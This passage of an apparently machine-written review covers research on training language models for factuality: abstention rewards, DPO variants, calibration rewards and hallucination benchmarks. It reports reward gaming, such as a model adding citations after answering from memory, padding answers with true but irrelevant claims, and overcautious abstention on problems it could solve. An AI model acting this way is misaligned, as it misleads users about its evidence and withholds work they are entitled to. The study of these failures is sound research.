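Setting the reward for honesty too high can make models call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 3, the coding model found nearly all the bugs but also called more than half of the correct programs buggy. The second code model, Phi-3.5-mini, identified only 52% of correct programs, down from 74%. At a ratio of 2, both models did about as well on correct programs as before training. The same coupling that causes the dip also causes these errors, because the push towards "buggy" spills over onto correct programs.

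#### Abstention

In the mathematics setting, "I don't know" replaces the bluff as the response with the sure payoff $b$. The attempt is giving an answer, which earns $r$ if it is correct. A collapse therefore means that the model responds "I don't know" even to questions it could answer correctly.

The actual reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for an error. Adding $\lambda$ to all three changes nothing in GRPO, and gives $b = \lambda$ for "I don't know" and $r = 1 + \lambda$ for a correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the threshold penalty was 2.34. Below that, it abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. At 2.9, it still answered 94% of them, because its accuracy rose fast enough. At 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

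With a penalty of 9.4 for each wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A model that judged each problem separately would still have answered the ones it always solved. Penalizing errors during training can therefore teach a model to abstain on every problem instead of recognizing what it knows.

These experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps, and many of the runs used to locate the thresholds were done only once. The experiments also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, and including it would move the threshold.

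### Better answers with weaker evidence

Even when a reward makes answers more accurate, the explanations can get worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical exam questions by searching guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts. The model then listed its evidence, with a citation for each claim. After SFT, one version received reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward.

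That version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but its rate of fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if the cited passage doesn't support it. Such a claim may still be true, so the rate reflects how well claims are supported more than whether they are accurate. Unsupported claims matter in medicine because a doctor may act on the model's explanation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends the right heart drug but says it cut events by 38%, when the trial found 14%.

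The model had apparently learned to answer from knowledge stored in its weights and add citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced the search results with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points. Another version was rewarded for a correct answer only if its citations supported its claims, and its accuracy fell by 17 points in the same test. With real search results, that version was as accurate as the original and fabricated 4.7% of its claims.

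Under the outcome reward, a combined quality score rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 even though factual support fell, because gains in correctness and consistency outweighed the drop. GPT-5.5 judged the claims and assigned the quality scores, and physicians who checked its verdicts on the claims largely agreed with them.

### Hallucination rates of released models

Concern about how reasoning training affects factual accuracy grew after April 2025, when OpenAI published its system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated more than the older o1. Yao and colleagues cite this result as one side of the dispute over whether reasoning training increases hallucination. Both were reasoning models, so the comparison can't show how reasoning training affects a model that hasn't had any.

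Later figures come from tests that define hallucination differently:

| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer | All questions the model did not answer correctly |
| LongFact and FActScore, as OpenAI reports them | A false claim | All factual claims in long answers |
| HalluHard | A claim whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support it | All claims that the judge could check |

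The choice of denominator can determine whether a model's error rate rises or falls. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. A newer version answers 80 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 10. Errors stay at 10% of all questions and fall from 14% to 11% of the answers given, but they rise from 25% to 50% of the questions not answered correctly.

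In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test appeared in November 2025. Grok 4 was the most accurate, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

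Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 43, with 65% of answers correct, and Claude Opus 5 at 37, with 61% correct. Fable 5's scores imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. That is roughly 60% of the 35% it didn't answer correctly, and the test defines this share as the hallucination rate. The lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have abstained on almost everything it didn't know. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the new version can't be compared with these.

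Error rates on long answers depend heavily on the topic. In 2025, OpenAI reported rates from 0.8% to 37.7% across tests of seven of its models without web access. On LongFact, which covers well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 models' rates fell to about 1%.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and another model continues each conversation. The tested model had to cite sources, and an automatic judge read those sources in full. For code, the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models in early 2026, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. In many of the remaining errors, the model cited a real source for details that the source didn't contain. A claim can fail this test and still be true, so the 30%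 figure is not the share of claims that were false.

Fan and colleagues also found that letting a model think before answering reduced hallucination, but more thinking did not always reduce it further. Errors became more common in later turns, as models built on earlier mistakes.

None of these figures can isolate the effect of reasoning training, because a new model usually also differs from its predecessor in size, pretraining data and every other stage of post-training, and developers rarely release the versions in between. Even the tested system may not be a single model, since Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 with an older Claude model as a fallback. The large rise on AA-Omniscience shows that factual accuracy could improve while developers kept training for reasoning, but the rise could have come from the model learning more facts in pretraining.

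Testing one model before and after a single training stage gives a cleaner comparison. In Becker and colleagues' test of OLMo 3 7B, described earlier, RLVR after SFT and DPO made biographies somewhat more accurate, although some of the gain may have come from the model declining to write about obscure people.

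## Training models directly to be factual

Most of the rewards described so far affect factual accuracy only indirectly. FLAME was an exception because part of its preference data ranked answers by how many of their claims a checker accepted. Other researchers have also trained models directly for accuracy, using preference pairs, rewards for short answers, and rewards for single claims or reasoning steps.

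### Preference pairs ranked by truth

DPO needs only pairs of answers with the better one marked, so a developer can mark the more accurate answer in each pair. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) did this before FLAME. The researchers had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, scored each biography for accuracy, and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. Ten biographies make up to 45 pairs, so a few hundred names are enough for a large dataset.

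Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography, so the researchers used two automatic scores. The first, FActScore, checks claims against Wikipedia. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and the base model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. This measures how sure the model is, which is only weak evidence of truth. As the paper describes it, the method also doesn't check whether the most common answer matches the claim, so a claim that Ma plays the flute would score highly if the model nearly always answered "cello".

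Training on responses ranked by FActScore increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of wrong ones on both biographies and medical questions. Ranking by the model's own confidence worked nearly as well. The preprint by Tian and colleagues reports error rates 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions, while the final version (2024) gives 53% and 50%. Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant, whereas the tuned models were trained on these two tasks, so some of the gap may come from that training.

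#### Correcting ordinary preference data

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct existing preference pairs. In their example, labelers prefer a fluent sentence that names Sydney as Australia's capital to the bare answer "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, needs one extra label per answer, marking it as factual or hallucinated. They used GPT-4o-mini to label a public set of about 80,000 pairs. They also added answers into which a model had inserted plausible errors, then balanced the dataset, which reduced it to 45,000 pairs.

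F-DPO changes two things. Label flipping swaps the two answers in any pair where the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. The second change is a margin in the loss. With $s(y)$ as in the earlier account of DPO, the loss for a pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \beta\lambda\big).$$

Pairs in which both answers have the same label keep the ordinary loss.

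The margin matters because ordinary DPO barely updates on a pair once the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. The strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where the gap is $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$. At a gap of 5, the update has 0.7% of its maximum strength. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a common value, the margin would be 10, and the update at a gap of 5 would still have 99% of its maximum strength.

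The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual reliability, which the paper calls the hallucination rate.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
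| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvement over the starting models. On Qwen3-8B, the margin helped more than flipping. Flipping alone lowered the rate from ordinary DPO's 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%, and the two together lowered it to 8.4%. Qwen3-8B also became slightly less helpful.

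GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so a model could improve its score by learning to make errors that GPT-4o-mini misses. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8). TruthfulQA is a more independent check, and it still showed a gain, though a much smaller one. Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer to 58.5% of multiple-choice questions after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before training and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. SFT on factually correct answers lowered the figure to 39.3%.

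#### Training on single sentences

A label for a whole answer is crude when the answer is long. Suppose the preferred biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected biography has five of each. DPO makes the two false sentences in the first more likely and the five true ones in the second less likely. Mask-DPO, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, introduced, removes those seven sentences from the loss. This is easy to do because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its sentences, so $s(y)$ splits into one term $s_i$ per sentence:

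$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in } y_w} s_i \;-\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in } y_l} s_j\Big).$$

The model therefore learns to write only the correct sentences in the preferred answer and to avoid only the false sentences in the rejected one.

Gu and colleagues used Mask-DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions, with a specialized model called ANAH-v2 labeling each sentence. On 177 test questions about other topics, the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 accepted rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO. Scores on FActScore, which was not used in training, followed the same order but differed less, at 19.4% before training, 23.4% after DPO and 25.6% after Mask-DPO. The mask therefore added about 9 percentage points when measured by ANAH-v2, which had also labeled the training data, and about 2 when measured by FActScore.

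The researchers also tried giving the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers. ANAH-v2's score then fell to 39.4%, below the model's starting score. As in FLAME's pilot study, the preferred answers probably contained facts that the model could not recall by itself.

### Questions unlike those in training

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Beyond Under-Alignment* whether training a model to write more accurate biographies also makes it more accurate on other tasks. They ranked biographies of famous people by FActScore, trained two Llama models on the resulting preference pairs, and then asked the models other kinds of questions. One set of questions contained false premises, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The results below are for DPO.

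| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, as in training | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
| Open-ended questions | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → 56.0% |
| Short factual questions | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |

Both models gained about five points on biographies, gained less on open-ended questions, and lost a few points on short ones. On questions with false premises, one model improved and the other got worse. The choice of algorithm again mattered a lot, with Llama 3 scoring between 47% and 86% on these questions depending on which of five preference-learning methods the researchers used.

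Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that training hardly changed the models' behavior on unfamiliar questions. They compared the tokens Llama 2 preferred before and after tuning, and found less than a third as many changes on open-ended questions as on biographies. Under-alignment fits the small gains in the second row, but it can't explain the 27 points that Llama 3 lost, since a model that had barely changed would have kept its old score. They ran the comparison only on Llama 2 and not on the false-premise questions, so the cause of that loss is still unknown.

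Their remedy adds preference pairs about individual facts. They asked the model repeatedly whether a statement from one of the biographies was true, kept the statements it judged correctly only some of the time, and paired its right verdicts with its wrong ones. With DPO, this raised Llama 3 to 77.3% on short questions and 67.3% on false premises, still well below the original 82.9%. The gain on false premises may come from practice at rejecting false statements, so the extra pairs may not have made the model more careful in general.

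Variety in the training data seems to help more than volume. Yuan and colleagues found that adding more biography pairs sharply lowered accuracy on short questions. Gu and colleagues compared training sets of about 2,700 questions and reached 69.0% with one question on each of 2,682 topics, against 65.0% with three questions on each of 894 topics. Their model had never trained on biographies, but its FActScore on them rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. It did this by writing less, which cut wrong claims per biography from 31.6 to 15.2 and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2.

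### Refusals and three-valued rewards

Training on a pair of attempted answers teaches a model which attempt is better, but not that it should have declined to answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early method for teaching a model when to decline. They had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. At test time, the model's confidence in the added phrase helped to rank its answers.

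R-Tuning's results were mostly good, with some exceptions. On one half of MMLU's subjects, LLaMA-13B's average precision was 68.9% after R-Tuning, compared with 51.9% after ordinary SFT. Average precision is high when ranking a model's answers by confidence puts the correct ones above the wrong ones. On unfamiliar topics from another dataset, R-Tuning helped the 13-billion-parameter model but made the 7-billion-parameter one slightly worse.

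Later researchers often use a blunter version that replaces the answer with "I don't know". This can make a model decline questions it could previously answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, using questions the model had failed in all of 256 attempts. The model then declined to answer 91% of the problems in an unrelated test of grade-school mathematics, and its accuracy on that test fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

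The labels also go out of date, because they record what a model could answer correctly before training. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current responses. TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct.

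GRPO compares each response with the average of its group, so the same "I don't know" can gain or lose. Suppose that a group of $n$ responses contains $c$ correct answers and $w$ wrong ones. The mean reward is $(c - w)/n$, and the advantage of an abstention is

$$0 - \frac{c - w}{n} = \frac{w - c}{n}.$$

Training favors abstaining on a question exactly when the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones. If two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.25. If four are right and two are wrong, the advantage is −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. Under a two-valued reward that treats abstentions as errors, an abstention can never have a positive advantage.

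Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's averages. The model abstained on the remaining questions.

| Training | Right / wrong, from memory | Right / wrong, with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% / 75.2% | 41.1% / 58.9% |
| SFT with refusals | 19.9% / 33.5% | 40.1% / 48.8% |
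| RL, two-valued reward | 36.7% / 63.3% | 52.2% / 47.7% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

When the model answered from memory, the three-valued reward led to 5.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the two-valued one, but also 42.8 fewer wrong ones. The three-valued reward is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.13 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. When the model was given documents, this threshold was about 0.27. The trained model also kept its ability in grade-school mathematics (84.6%), so it had not simply learned to decline everything.

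Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 cut errors further but made the model abstain more than seemed useful, while lowering it to −0.5 increased errors. A more elaborate reward gave +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in 256 attempts. It did slightly worse than the plain version, probably because those labels, too, were fixed in advance.

### Rewarding an honest probability

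A three-valued reward fixes one threshold during training, although a doctor and a quiz player would want different ones. The alternative is to have the model answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

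$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

Suppose that the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the reward is $1 - (1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $-q^2$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last form shows that, for any answer the model gives, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, because any other confidence subtracts the squared gap between $q$ and $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, stating 100% earns 0.40, and stating 0% earns nothing.

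Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence. With the correctness reward added, that answer scores 0, which is less than an honest attempt with some chance of success would earn on average.

Logarithmic scoring is not safe in this respect. For a given answer, stating an honest probability also earns the highest average score, but the penalties have no upper limit. If this score is added to the reward for correctness, an answer with an honest 50% probability earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. The absurd answer still earns 0, so it beats every honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

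Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares accuracy and expected calibration error on that task and six others.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
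|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the task it was trained for and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The model in the second row is a weak baseline because its training did not address stated confidence. A fairer comparison is with an approach that trains a second model to predict whether the first is right. This did almost as well but requires two models. On mathematics, both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10.

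Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from having the model write about its doubts. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

### Rewards for long answers

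An answer of several paragraphs has no single $c$. Existing reasoning models do badly on such answers, according to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta. Across six tests, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims had support, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. They set out to train a model to reason about facts, with GRPO and a reward that covers the whole answer:

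$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{better than the original model's answer}\}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those claims that VeriScore, an automated checker, finds support for on the web. A language model makes the comparison in the last term. A badly formatted response gets −1.

The first term alone favors short answers. An answer with five claims, all true, scores 5/6, or 0.83, while one with 40 claims, 30 of them true, scores 30/41, or 0.73. The second term rewards detail. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 1.01 for the shorter answer and 1.08 for the longer one.

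That creates another way to exploit the reward. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, added that details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim was true, but almost none answered the question. The third term is meant to discourage such responses.

The table shows how training with each reward changed Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

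| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the highest share of supported claims, but also the answers that GPT-4o preferred least often. A developer who looked only at supported claims would have chosen this reward. The paper's main model was trained with the accuracy and comparison terms but not the detail term, although the paper's summary describes all three. DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore reached almost the same accuracy (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

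Even the main model remains unreliable on hard subjects. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half were still unsupported.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), Li and Ng reward the model for a correct answer and also for each sentence in its chain of thought that follows from supplied evidence. In *FaithRL* (2026), Gui, Li and colleagues object that a model can collect this second reward with true but irrelevant sentences. Their checker tests whether each step uses the evidence that the question requires.

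FaithRL applies Mask-DPO's idea to GRPO. If a response scores above its group's average, training reinforces only the steps that the evidence supports. If it scores below average, training discourages only the unsupported steps, so supported early steps aren't penalized when the response goes wrong later.

The reward for the answer itself also adapts to the model. Before training, the researchers measure how often the model is right ($x_0$) and how often it is wrong ($y_0$). A correct response then earns $y_0$, a wrong one $-x_0$, and declining a question that has an answer earns 0. For such a question, answering is worthwhile above a confidence of

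$$\frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}.$$

The threshold is 62% for a model that is right 54% of the time and wrong 33%, and 79% for one that is right 59% of the time and wrong 16%. Under this rule, a model that already makes fewer errors has to be more cautious.

Every prompt included documents, and the researchers had removed a necessary one from some prompts, for which declining was the correct response. These are the averages over three sets of questions:

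| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% / 30.4% | 67.8% / 16.2% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 80.7% / 16.1% | 82.8% / 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% / 13.1% | 82.2% / 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% / 9.8% | 82.4% / 7.3% |

FaithRL's advantage over TruthRL is clear for Llama and small for Qwen. The reasoning changed more, with the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rising from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. That share hardly changed with the other two rewards. FaithRL needs training data with the evidence marked for every question, and about 14% more computing time. The tests measure how well a model uses documents it is given, which is a different skill from recalling facts.

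RLCR did worse than the untrained models in this comparison, which conflicts with Damani and colleagues' results. But this result is hard to trust. Gui and colleagues withheld RLCR's low-confidence answers, and when they did the same with a model trained with plain GRPO, its share of wrong answers rose from 16.1% to 35.2%. Withholding answers can't create new errors, so something else in the set-up must have differed.

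### Limits that the methods share

All of these methods depend on a checker, usually another language model. The choice of checker matters more for long answers than for short ones. When Wei and colleagues had three models grade TruthRL's short answers on CRAG, the rate of wrong answers stayed between 18% and 20%. For long answers, Gu and colleagues found that DPO pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 gave better results than pairs ranked by FActScore. The advantage was 12 points when ANAH-v2 graded the results but less than 1 when FActScore did, so a model trained against one checker partly learns what that checker accepts.

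Many claims cannot be checked quickly and easily. Tian and colleagues only covered people and illnesses with Wikipedia pages. VeriScore originally took two minutes to check each answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the checker on 32 high-end processors, as many as they used for training. They did not have people verify the results, which would have cost about $4 per answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It prepares a checklist of verified facts that the base model can already state and rewards answers for covering them, while a separate reward model scores truthfulness. Neither approach helps much with a legal question that depends on last month's ruling, or with a true claim that nobody has written down. A checker that treats unsupported claims as false will train a model to leave them out, even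 when they are true.

Caution has drawbacks even when it reduces errors. TruthRL raised Llama's abstentions from about 15% of questions to 48% when it answered from memory. Nearly all of the added abstentions replaced errors, but users may well go elsewhere if a model answers only about half their questions. TruthRL also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Training a model to be truthful also cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. It can bring out a little more of what the model has stored, and the two-valued reward raised Llama's correct answers from 32.1% to 36.7%. But on the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

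Search can supply facts that are obscure or newer than a model's training data, without retraining, by putting retrieved documents in the prompt. In Wei and colleagues' tests, before training with the three-valued reward, adding documents raised Llama's correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its errors also rose slightly because it abstained less often. After that training, the same documents raised correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4%, while errors fell a little. Retrieved pages can also be irrelevant or wrong, so a model with a search engine still needs to recognize when it has no good answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore applies refusal training to such systems, with a refusal as the target when the model lacks the answer.
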